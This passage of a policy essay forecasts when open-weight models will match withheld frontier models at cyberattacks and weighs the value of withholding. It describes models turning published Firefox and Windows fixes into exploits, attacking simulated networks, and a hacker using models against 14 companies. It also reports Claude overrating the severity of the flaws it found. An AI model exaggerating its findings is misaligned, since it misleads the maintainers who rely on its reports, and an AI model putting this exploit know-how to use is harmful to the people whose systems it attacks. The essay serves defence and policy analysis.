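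Lambert measured from when a laboratory first has an ability, so his forecast counts from late February. Ball wrote that Anthropic had had the model for about six weeks by 7 April. On that basis, GLM-5.3 arrived right at the early end of Lambert's range. If the count started on 7 April instead, the range would begin more than a month after GLM-5.3 arrived.

Stamos predicted the right kind of event but placed it six to eight weeks too late, a small error for such an informal estimate. Ball's date was probably a month or two too early if the ability in question is building exploits. GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. OpenAI did not pass Mythos Preview on that benchmark until GPT-5.6, as SC Media reported in July. The estimate of a 6 to 18 month lead over OpenAI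 was therefore much too long.

Anthropic's June forecast is harder to score. It looks too slow, because the first open-weight model at roughly this level arrived more than three months before the start of the forecast range. But Anthropic predicted that "many" companies would reach this level, and only two have so far. The range ends in June 2027, so the forecast could still prove correct.

The Five Eyes statement was so vague that it could hardly have turned out wrong. It doesn't mention open models or say what will take months. CyberScoop took it to mean that such abilities would be broadly available to the public within the year, and on that reading the prediction came true within ten weeks.

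These scores also depend on counting GLM-5.3 as a match for Mythos. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". That is fair for exploits but too strong for attacks on whole networks. If a match has to include such attacks, the open equivalent came later than August, and the forecasts of six months or more look more accurate.

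Current test results were a poor guide to even the next few weeks. In July Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the software company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. He was right at the time, since Kimi K3 completed no exploits in that month's government tests, but GLM-5.3 launched within weeks. In the same article, another company's chief executive claimed that open-weight models match the current month's frontier "in a few weeks", which was much too short an estimate.

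Few people forecast when a model as capable as Mythos Preview would run on cheap hardware. Epoch AI's general finding that small models match the frontier within a year would put the date at April 2027 or earlier. GLM-5.3-Flash may have brought it forward. jyn.dev, a programmer's blog, estimated in September that Flash needs $5,000 to $15,000 of equipment, and described it running at about 20 tokens a second on a graphics card costing around $6,000. But the author had no benchmark scores for Flash. The Chrome exploit that Flash built in Anthropic's trial shows that the model is useful to an attacker, but not that it matches Mythos Preview.

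### A forecast for Mythos 5's level

The next level to forecast is Claude Mythos 5's. Its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5, came out with guardrails on 9 June 2026, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. The download page for *GLM-5.3* lists Fable 5 at 78.0% on ExploitBench. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, Mythos 5 nearly completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network attack. An open model would have to do about as well on both tests to count as a match.

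| Lag added to 9 June 2026 | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|
| 106 days (time to parity) | 23 September 2026 |
| 129 to 143 days (Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3) | 16 to 30 October 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI) | 9 October 2026 to 9 January 2027 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | About 30 November 2026 |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) | 9 December 2026 to 9 January 2027 |

The September and October dates passed without a known match. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench scores of 52 to 61% are well short of 78%. The exploit skill of the open models released since mid-October is unknown.

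Open models seem closer to restricted ones on network attacks. In November the testing company Vals gave models two simulated corporate networks to break into. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. On the harder network, where models had to get from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model achieved 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

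GPT-6 Sol is newer than Mythos 5, so an open model that comes this close to it may already be near Mythos 5's level on network attacks. Mythos 5 has no score on the same networks, so this is unconfirmed. Getting through a network also often takes little exploit skill, and in Anthropic's September tests the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built no working exploits. As of 5 December, nobody has shown that an open model matches Mythos 5 at exploits, and AISI's range has five weeks left.

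### Probabilities by month

Spreading the probability evenly across AISI's 4 to 7 months would have put 62% of it before 5 December and none after 9 January. That is too confident, since AISI measured lags of up to 10 months in 2025. A more realistic assumption is that the lag has an even chance of being under six months, and an 80% chance of falling between four and nine. These numbers are a judgement based on the measured lags. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, fits them well:

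P(arrival within t months) = Φ(ln(t / 6) / 0.316)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. At t = 6 the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%. The table gives the probability for each month, first as it would have looked in June and then under three assumptions about the situation on 5 December.

| Arrival of an open match for Mythos 5 | Forecast from June | No match by 5 December | No match, and three months' extra delay | No match, but a 25% chance that a finished model is waiting |
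|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of October 2026 | 22% | – | – | – |
| November | 21% | – | – | – |
| December | 20% | 32% | 5% | 49% |
| January 2027 | 15% | 28% | 16% | 21% |
| February | 9% | 17% | 21% | 13% |
| March | 6% | 11% | 21% | 8% |
| Later | 6% | 12% | 37% | 9% |

If none of the current open models is a match, there is about a 60% chance that one will arrive by the end of January. There is also perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that one of the untested models is already a match. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most likely candidate, but its predecessor scored only 32% on ExploitBench, so it would have had to improve a lot. Outsiders may take a while to find out. CAISI and Anthropic published their results on GLM-5.3 three to six weeks after its weights appeared.

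The column with extra delay covers two possibilities. Mythos 5 may be about three months ahead of the trend, and open models may not repeat that jump. Or the leading open developers may stop publishing, and the next-best one would have to catch up. Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days in general ability, so three months is a reasonable guess for that case too.

If every capable developer stopped releasing weights, no open match would arrive. A 20% chance of that would cut each probability in the table by a fifth. Z.ai took a small step in that direction when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, though it then published them. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

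The last column shows the effect of a stronger model that an open-weight developer has finished but not released. It assumes a 25% chance that such a model exists and will appear before the new year. Stamos told Axios in June that Chinese developers might well have very good models in private, though he offered no evidence. An unreleased *closed* model doesn't change the date when open-weight models reach Mythos 5's level, because that level is fixed, but it means that the lag before they reach some higher level has already begun.

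### The level after that

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already set a higher level. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) described a new AISI network, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done slightly better than Mythos 5 on the older network, failed every time.

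The newer Astra model typically needed about 15 hours and $168. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, going from no successes to success in every completed run looks like another jump in capability.

jyn.dev listed a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench by mid-September. Adding AISI's 4 to 7 months gives an open match between about mid-January and mid-April 2027. The same post puts the GLM models' past lag at 3 to 6 months, yet expects one at Astra's level only by about September 2027. The extra caution is sensible. If Astra is as far above the trend as Mythos Preview was, and open models don't repeat the jump this time, the match would come between August and November 2027. ExploitBench won't be enough to confirm it, because Astra has already reached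 the maximum score there. Testers would need to run the open model on something like Zero Energy.

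## What withholding is worth when an open equivalent is coming

If an open-weight match will probably arrive four to nine months after a closed model, withholding the closed model only delays attackers. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. Its value depends heavily on how quickly people install the fixes, and a delay of about five months helps little if they install them slowly.

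### Marginal risk

Attackers already have other tools, so releasing a model usually adds less harm than the total they could do with it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added harm marginal risk. To estimate it, an analyst describes the threat, works out what risks and defences would exist without open models, looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how defenders could respond, and states the assumptions.

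Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models to be low when used to automate the search for software flaws. In 2024 they knew of no attacker who had successfully used one for this, and attackers and defenders had long had other tools for it. But the researchers assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and use them. They also didn't assess exploit building, so their conclusion is a poor guide to a model like GLM-5.3.

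The benefit of withholding a model depends a lot on what else is available at the time. In April 2026 no known open model could build a full browser exploit, so publishing the weights of Claude Mythos Preview would have given attackers a new capability. After GLM-5.3 came out in August, publishing a second model with similar abilities would have added much less. The benefit of withholding Mythos Preview therefore mostly ended in August, at least for exploit building.

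A release decision can't rest on marginal risk alone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't compare that risk with the benefits of releasing a model, or account for the downsides of withholding it.

### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time lag between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

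Toner thinks it is a mistake to try to keep a given ability from attackers indefinitely, because reproducing it gets cheaper every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors would only have to watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She still supports delaying the spread of dangerous abilities for a while, if people use the time.

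*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between controlling an ability and adapting to it. Withholding and guardrails are forms of control. Adaptation reduces the harm from an ability people already have, and can do so at three points. If someone planned to attack a power company, better detection of intruders and a credible threat of prosecution could discourage the attempt, stronger network defences could make it fail, and spare equipment and a repair plan could shorten the blackout if the attack succeeded.

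Many of these measures don't require access to the withheld model. A hospital can test its backups or retire an old server as soon as it knows that better attacks are coming. Toner therefore recommends lengthening the buffer by both delaying the spread of an ability and forecasting it earlier. For this kind of preparation, a month of extra warning is worth about as much as a month of extra delay.

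### A simple calculation

The following formula is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in 2026. Suppose that the withheld model could exploit a certain number of flaws. While only defenders have the model, they remove the remaining flaws at a rate of r per month, so r = 0.15 means that roughly 15% of what is left disappears each month. An open equivalent arrives after T months, when a share e^(−rT) of the flaws remains. If harm is proportional to the flaws left at that point, withholding avoids this share of it:

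1 − e^(−rT)

The baseline is publishing the model on the first day, when attackers could have exploited all the flaws. In both cases, repairs continue after the model becomes public. If the repair rate is the same, repairs reduce the later harm by the same proportion and don't change the result.

| Repair rate r | Time to remove half the flaws | Harm avoided, T = 2 months | T = 5 months | T = 10 months |
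|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 months | 4% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 14 months | 9.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.15 | 4.6 months | 26% | 53% | 78% |
| 0.40 | 1.7 months | 55% | 86% | 98% |

With fast repairs, a five-month window avoids about half the harm. With slow repairs, it avoids less than a tenth.

The avoided share depends only on the product of r and T, so doubling the speed of repairs has the same effect as doubling the window. Speeding up repairs is probably easier. In the earlier illustration of training costs, doubling a leader's compute advantage added at most 3.6 months to the lag. If repairs are slow (r = 0.02), extending the window from five months to eight would raise the avoided share from 9.5% to only 15%. Raising r to 0.05 with a five-month window would bring it to 22%.

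GLM-5.3 arrived 4.2 to 4.7 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Withholding a model for that long avoids 47 to 51% of the harm at r = 0.15 and 8 to 9% at r = 0.02. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which would avoid about 7% of the harm at r = 0.15 and about 1% at r = 0.02.

These are shares of the harm. If attackers would have done little with an open Mythos anyway, as Nathan Lambert later argued, even a large share would be a small amount of harm.

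### How fast repairs could be

Historical evidence supports the slow end of the table. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack et al., 2022) found that flaws in open-source software last about four years on average, from around two years in Chromium, the basis of Chrome, to around seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. Their lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, as the formula assumes. A four-year average corresponds to an r of about 0.02. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) gives averages of 847 to 1,473 days for different collections of software packages, or an r of about 0.02 to 0.04.

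But probably nobody knew about the flaw for most of that time. A model that is good at finding flaws could remove much of the wait. Companies can fix a flaw much faster once they know about it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 63 days to fix known flaws in the software sector, which would correspond to an r of almost 0.5. The middle value of 0.15 allows an average of nearly seven months to find a flaw, write and test a fix, and install it, which seems achievable for a browser that updates itself.

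It is much less realistic for the machines that run factories and water plants. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations that have such equipment installed fixes at least monthly. Some of the equipment is so old that its manufacturer no longer provides fixes.

A published fix that nobody has installed can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. So r should count only installed fixes. Landolt and colleagues calculate that attackers stop relying on published fixes only if every user installs them within about two weeks.

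Landolt and colleagues model a contest in which attackers try to exploit flaws before defenders fix them, and an AI developer decides when each side gets a new model. Defenders gain very little when both sides get it at the same time, because they have more steps to complete than attackers do. Withholding the model from everyone gives defenders no advantage either. Giving defenders early access works better. For Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the modeled contest was 0.27 with early access, compared with 0.34 with immediate public release.

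They estimated the best window for Mythos Preview at about 168 days, but that number isn't very reliable. It assumes a contest over two flaws, and with one flaw the window is half as long. It also depends on a chosen cost of delay and on skill estimates from a panel of experts simulated by a language model. The contest also assumes that attackers have to wait for the developer to release its model, but GLM-5.3 arrived before 168 days had passed, so a developer couldn't have had a window that long even if it wanted one.

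### Changing the assumptions

The formula leaves out a good deal. The table below changes one assumption at a time, always starting from a five-month window.

| Assumption changed | Fast repairs (r = 0.15) | Slow repairs (r = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 9.5% |
| The owners of half the flaws lack the model and repair at r = 0.02 | 31% | 9.5% |
| New flaws appear each month, equal to 2% of the original number | 46% | 0% |
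| Attackers have about a 10% chance each month of getting the model early | 43% | 7.5% |
| The open model can exploit two-thirds of the flaws, and a full match takes 10 months | 61% | 12% |
| Withholding delays the open model by another two months | 65% | 13% |

According to IAPS, Project Glasswing initially appeared to leave out the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, and it was unclear how much of the support reached open-source maintainers.

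Whose software gets checked matters more than which organisations have access to the model. If Microsoft uses the model to fix Windows, a small business benefits by installing the update and never needs the model. But the business gets no help with a badly configured server or a program written only for its own use.

Access to a model also isn't enough for an organisation that lacks the staff to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue that governments should decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools they can run, and send engineers to install them. They compare a window without such work to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept infections down for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had been vaccinated and the vaccines were weaker than those used elsewhere. The comparison fits hospitals and water companies, which may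 be no better prepared after a five-month window than before it.

Programmers keep introducing new flaws as they write code. If they add a share a of the original number each month, and defenders remove a share r of the flaws that remain, the total settles at a/r of the original number, however long the window lasts. With a = 0.02 and r = 0.15, at least 13% of the original number remains. If r is only 0.02, new flaws appear as fast as defenders remove old ones, and the window doesn't reduce the total.

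The 2025 paper *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the more hopeful point that any *fixed* system has a finite number of flaws. Developers can get closer to that situation by using AI to check new code before they ship it. A stronger model could help most here in the long run, because a flaw caught before release doesn't have to be patched on a million machines.

**Early access for attackers.** Withholding doesn't delay attackers who steal the model or build their own. Just Security, an online journal about security law, reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. If attackers get access early at a rate of λ per month, the expected share of avoided harm becomes

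r / (r + λ) × (1 − e^(−(r + λ)T))

When λ is zero, this expression reduces to the simple formula. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same expression for the chance that a defender has protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model. In one example, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window protects the defender in only 11% of cases, and an endless window would barely raise that figure.

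Commey argues more broadly that withholding a model delays some people more than others. A foreign intelligence agency may find a substitute quickly, while a small charity that maintains open-source software has to wait for a free download. Withholding then gives the agency more time with an ability the charity lacks. If a state already has an equivalent model, withholding deprives only defenders.

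The case for withholding therefore depends mainly on less capable attackers, who would also have to wait for a model they can download. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping a model under the developer's control was the best policy in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages aren't probabilities, but they suggest that the number of attackers who can act only with a free model matters a lot. Nobody has measured that number.

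GLM-5.3 is only a partial substitute for Mythos Preview, solving about two-thirds as many exploit tasks in the same time. If a third of the flaws stay out of reach until a better open model arrives, withholding keeps attackers from exploiting those flaws for longer. This extra protection is probably smaller than the table suggests, since an attacker with a weaker model can often compensate by making more attempts.

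Different abilities also spread at different times, which a single value of T can't represent. Withholding Mythos Preview delayed the spread of the ability to find flaws only slightly. It delayed the ability to develop exploits by more than four months, and the ability to attack whole networks possibly by longer.

Withholding a closed model could delay the open equivalent if rivals train their models on its answers, because selling even a guarded version gives them some answers to copy. But GLM-5.3 probably learned most of its exploit skill from practice, not from copied answers. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, and a comparable open model still arrived within five months. It might have arrived sooner if Z.ai had been able to buy answers from Mythos Preview, though there is little evidence that the difference would have been large.

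Announcing a model may also help rivals catch up sooner, because once they know that a model can build browser exploits, they have a good reason to train for that skill.

### Do open models make the debate moot?

In late June 2026, Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from criminals was an unwinnable battle. He wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 running on their desktop computer.

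Uren's main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two closed models that were no longer the best available. The hacker carelessly revealed his name and city by editing his CV on a server he was using for attacks. He often gave the models only vague instructions and let them work out the details. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on local hardware.

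This argument is strong for ordinary hacking, because withholding Mythos Preview added almost no protection against attacks that older models already made possible.

The argument is weaker for advanced exploits. Uren noted that Kimi 2.5, an open model from January, was worse than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws, and that criminals couldn't yet get an open model to run a whole campaign by itself. GLM-5.3 arrived seven to nine weeks after his article. At r = 0.15, defenders would remove another 21 to 27% of the remaining flaws in that time, which is well worth having.

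At r = 0.02, they would remove only 3 or 4%. Uren is then nearly right that the debate about access is moot, and clearly right to advise improving security instead. So the disagreement is more about how much defenders can fix before open models catch up than about whether those models will catch up.

### Should attention go to models that are already open?

Soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June, Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who use a closed model leave a record with its developer. Even if the attackers get past the guardrails, investigators might later use that record to find out who their targets were and how they worked. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on eight rented or purchased AI chips leaves no such record.

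An open model can therefore add risk even if it is less capable than the closed models attackers can already use. Capability tests don't measure this difference. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should count the loss of these records as part of the marginal risk.

Saxe also complained that defenders couldn't use Mythos, and the timing strengthens the complaint. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic had just withdrawn both Mythos and Fable because US export controls covered all foreign nationals and were too complicated to follow. Landolt and colleagues found no benefit from withholding a model from both attackers and defenders. Defenders lose their advantage while developers of open models keep working.

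However, Saxe was probably too early in his forecast about exploits. He expected models at GLM-5.2's level and beyond to find unknown flaws and build reliable exploits for them, which fits GLM-5.3 better than GLM-5.2.

He would give many more defenders access to the best closed models, even if some attackers also got access. The formula with early access shows when this is worthwhile. If r is 0.05, attackers have about a 2% chance of getting access each month, and the window lasts five months, withholding avoids 21% of the harm. If wider access doubled r to 0.10, the avoided share would rise to 32%, even with the attackers' monthly chance raised to about 10%.

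Wider access is worthwhile only if it speeds up repairs. If the new users mostly find more flaws for the same overworked maintainers to fix, r may hardly change, while attackers will still have gained a way to access the model. Saxe's proposal is more convincing for companies that can fix and update their own systems.

### Does each new model open a new window?

When an open model matches an earlier closed one, defenders may already have something better. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was available to selected users before GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. If this continues, defenders could always have a better model than the best open one, and a short lag between closed and open models would matter less. Landolt and colleagues similarly treat each new model as the start of a separate window.

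This argument has some merit, because a stronger model can find flaws that the earlier one missed, and defenders can fix some of them before any open model can exploit them. Toner accepts that newer models can help defend against older ones, but only to some extent and in some cases.

A newer model may also have little advantage over open ones. On CyberGym, for example, GLM-5.3 already matches the best closed models. Pilz and colleagues add that some abilities may favour attackers no matter how good the defender's model is.

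The windows also overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* describes the flaws from Project Glasswing as the first of many waves that may come in quick succession. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Even at r = 0.15, defenders would have removed only about 27% of the flaws in the first wave by then. If the same people have to handle the second wave, they will get through both more slowly.

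Organisations that rarely install updates gain the least from a new window. A newer model may lead to hundreds of fixes, but an organisation that installs none of them is no safer, and may be worse off because attackers can study the fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites work by Garfinkel and Dafoe showing that extra investment tends to favour attackers when both sides invest little. Continuous access to the best models is therefore most useful to companies like Google, which can update hundreds of millions of browsers, and much less useful to a water company with two IT staff.

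### Does restriction concentrate power?

The Stimson Center, a US foreign-policy think tank, objects that withholding leaves a few companies and government agencies to decide who gets powerful AI. Users can't easily check what those companies claim about their models, and other countries may turn to Chinese models once they learn that the US can cut them off at short notice.

A safety measure can also give a company hidden control over its customers and competitors. When Fable 5 launched, for example, Anthropic's safeguards switched users to an older model if they seemed to be collecting answers to train a model of their own. Users had no way of knowing this had happened. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later.

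Commey adds that a company earns money from controlled access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so it may restrict a model for longer than is best for society. Companies that publish weights can have the opposite bias, since they gain users while misuse harms other people. In either case, the developer's preference is weak evidence about the right policy.

The Stimson Center also argues that restrictions take money and attention away from repairs, but this is harder to accept. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for 2027, but there is no sign that it did so to pay for restrictions on AI. Anthropic combined the restriction with usage credits and donations for defenders. A government can limit access to a model and pay for repairs at the same time, and the formula suggests it should do both or neither.

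A short lag weakens both the case for withholding and the objection that withholding gives the developer too much power. If an open equivalent arrives after five months, defenders lose their head start and Anthropic loses most of its exclusive control over the capability. The Stimson Center itself accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

But repeated temporary restrictions can add up to a permanent one. If developers withhold every new model until an open equivalent appears, only a small group ever has access to the best model available at the time. Anyone who defends withholding each new model because open models have yet to match it has to weigh this unequal access every time.

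## What defenders did with the head start, and what followed

For about four and a half months in 2026, selected defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview while nobody could download a model that built exploits about as well. Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. It is unknown how many of the fixes users had installed when GLM-5.3 arrived in August.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

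The figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws covers about 50 partners in Project Glasswing and comes from an update Anthropic published on 22 May. Within a month, most of the partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

The update doesn't give the number of these flaws that the partners fixed, but they were clearly doing a lot of repair work. One Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many fixes as usual, and Microsoft expected its batches of fixes to keep growing for some time. The head start may have done the most good here, because so many people use these companies' products. But outsiders have little information to check this against. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing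 had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

There is better information about Anthropic's own scan of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard, which showed these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
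| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | unknown |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. The firms had reviewed only about one in six candidates, and they confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without this check. Maintainers had fixed 12% of everything reported to them.

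*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the figures closest in date to GLM-5.3's arrival, with 26,153 candidate flaws and 421 fixes as of early September. Even if every user had installed every fix, less than 2% of the candidate flaws had been removed when a comparable open model appeared. By the earlier formula for the value of withholding, the head start avoided roughly that share of the harm these flaws could do. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first and misses some unannounced fixes. But even three times as many fixes would cover only about 5% of the candidates.

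The main constraint is people's time. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, check that no fix exists and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design the fix. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Four months later, it still described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

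Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That was over three times as many as the maintainers had fixed by November. A good part of the repair work in 2026 therefore didn't depend on the withheld model.

### Were the findings worth fixing?

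VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, thinks the project has achieved little. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck also counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, only 15 more than in September.

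The count of 15 new fixes is misleading because the ledger lists only about a fifth of the findings and Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. The dashboard shows 208 new fixes over the same two months. VulnCheck is still right that the backlog is enormous. Even at the dashboard's pace, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the 4,458 reports they haven't yet fixed.

The low number of exploited flaws may mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders found and fixed the useful ones in time, which was the purpose of the head start. The count of 442 probably leaves out most of the flaws that partners found in their own products.

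There is better evidence that Claude exaggerated the flaws' severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had assessed 25 reports from Anthropic by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. The security firms' 94% figure doesn't contradict this, because they count a bug as real even if it can't do much damage or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

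The duplicates in the ledger may matter more for decisions about withholding a model. They rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck takes to mean that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws before Anthropic reports them. If so, attackers with a similar model could presumably find them too, and defenders lose part of their head start when a flaw waits months for review.

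### Mozilla's repairs

Firefox is the best-documented success. Mozilla had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security bugs for Firefox 148, released in February. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview led to another 271 fixes, released in Firefox 150 in April. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

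Mozilla had advantages over the average open-source project. It has a paid team, which put other work aside, and it controls how its software reaches users. Firefox downloads updates in the background, so a user only has to restart the browser to install them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change to both better models and much better harnesses, and doesn't separate the two effects.

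Mozilla concluded from its experience that defenders can eventually run out of flaws to fix. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that a human can find and Mythos Preview can't. If finding flaws becomes easy for everyone, defenders can find them before attackers do.

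This account of where browsers are heading is plausible, but nobody knows how many flaws remain in Firefox. The 423 already fixed could be most of the total or only a small share. A test in October suggested that the search was far from finished.

### Why a published fix helps attackers

Firefox's source code is public, so when a developer repairs a flaw, anyone can see the changed lines. Users keep running the old version until Mozilla tests and releases the new one and they restart their browsers. During this patch gap, an attacker can compare the two versions to find the flaw. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private, but attackers can still compare the old and new compiled programs, which takes more work.

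Experts used to need weeks to turn a released fix into a working attack. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread 59 days after Microsoft had released the fix for the flaw it used. In a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or longer after the fix to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Software companies built their update schedules around delays of this length.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tests how much models speed up writing exploits for flaws that already have a public fix. The Anthropic team chose 18 security fixes in Firefox's JavaScript engine that had been public for at least 90 days. For each fix, a model received the changed code, the severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the repair. It had no internet access. The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one,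 to prove it had found the right flaw. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file the engine shouldn't be able to reach.

The team ran a similar test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without access to the source code. Here success meant turning an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine. Each model had three tries at each flaw.

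| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, flaws triggered | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox engine, working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows kernel, flaws triggered | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows kernel, full control | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The median time between a fix becoming visible and the release containing it was 19 days. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them, so those ratings are a poor guide to which updates can wait.

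These results overstate what an attacker could do with the exploits alone. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine by itself, without the browser's sandbox, and the Windows attacks only work for someone who already has an account on the machine. Attackers also have to choose targets and avoid detection. In June, Anthropic still controlled who could use Mythos Preview, the most capable model for attacking the patch gap, and while the head start lasted, mostly defenders had access to it. With its safeguards turned off, Opus 4.8, the best public model tested, produced two Firefox exploits and none for Windows.

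### The same attack with an open model

By October, GLM-5.3 could do this too. In a study published on 29 October, Epoch AI used it to build working exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian report on the study, describes how Epoch AI tested the model. Epoch AI told it which version of the browser to attack and gave it the public code changes made since that version's release. The model had to identify which changes were security fixes, whereas Anthropic had given its models the right ones. It also had to get past the sandbox. An attack counted only if opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

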